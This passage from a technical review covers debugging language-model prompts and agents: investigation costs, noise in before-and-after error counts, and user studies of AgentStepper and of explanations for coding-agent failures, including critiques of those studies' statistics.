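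Scores and edits differ little in cost. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the 60 answers would cost about $0.90. The 41 passes for ablation by sentence would cost about $0.45, if the service returned the necessary probabilities. A complete CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90, including the search for the behaviour and the final check, but not running the model under study. A cheaper investigator reduced this by more than 90%. An hour of a developer's time costs far more than any of these, so whether the result leads to a repair matters more than saving runs.

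A developer with a fault that occurs every time may need only one or two answers per edit. Rarer faults need more. With $n$ answers before and after an edit, and failure rates near one half, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

which is 25 percentage points for 30 answers and 44 for 10. The fall from 26 errors to 1 is far outside this range, but many useful edits have smaller effects.

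Editing also becomes hard when the developer doesn't know what to count. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to compare two groups of ten short texts that a language model had written from slightly different prompts. Switching the doctor's name between Li and Smith changed the doctor's gender in the texts, and fewer than 60% of people noticed. Switching a farm's location between Kansas and Kenya changed the crops, but only 25% noticed, and 54% reported other differences that were random variation.

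More people found the differences when the researchers showed them words that occurred systematically more often in one group, such as "maize" and "beans". These highlights come from counting words in the *outputs*, so they can help a developer see what an edit has changed, including side effects, but they don't show which edit to make.

### Debuggers for agents

When a language model works as an agent, the prompt grows with every step, and the fault may lie in the software around the model. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent. The paper's tool shows a run as a conversation between the program, the model and its tools, with a one-sentence summary of each step and a record of every change to the code. Developers can pause the agent, edit a prompt or a tool call, and let it continue.

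Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates used either AgentStepper or the raw logs to study recorded runs. On questions about what an agent had done, the two groups scored about the same, with medians of 67% and 64%. Participants also looked for two bugs, and diagnosed them correctly in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with the logs. They rated their frustration at 2.4 on a seven-point scale with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs.

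Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on both bugs, but this is doubtful. For each bug, 3 of 5 people succeeded with the tool and 1 of 6 without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.24 under Fisher's exact test. Still, the gain has a plausible explanation. In one of the runs, one of the agent's tools reported a code change that it hadn't made, and the record of code changes showed this. A heatmap could at most have highlighted the false report, which the model was right to take into account. Participants only had to identify the bugs, so the study doesn't show whether live editing helps anyone repair an agent.

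*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a failed run to 20 people, half of them software developers: the raw record, the record with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and a structured report with a diagram, a diagnosis and recommended fixes. The table shows the developers' averages.

| Measure | Raw record | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
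|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Root cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Quality of proposed fix, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Two experts rated the proposed fixes, but nobody applied them. The report also had an advantage on this measure, because people could copy its recommendations. Each participant saw a different failure in each condition. In more than half of the failures in the collection, the agent had reached its step limit, a fact that a report can include explicitly. The paper is also inconsistent in places, with 1 of 32 failures attributed to planning in a table but 43.8% in the text.

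The middle column is still a useful standard for attribution tools, because any developer can paste a failed run into a chatbot and ask what went wrong. In this small study, doing so raised the share of correct diagnoses from 42% to 68%. Nobody in either study received attribution scores.
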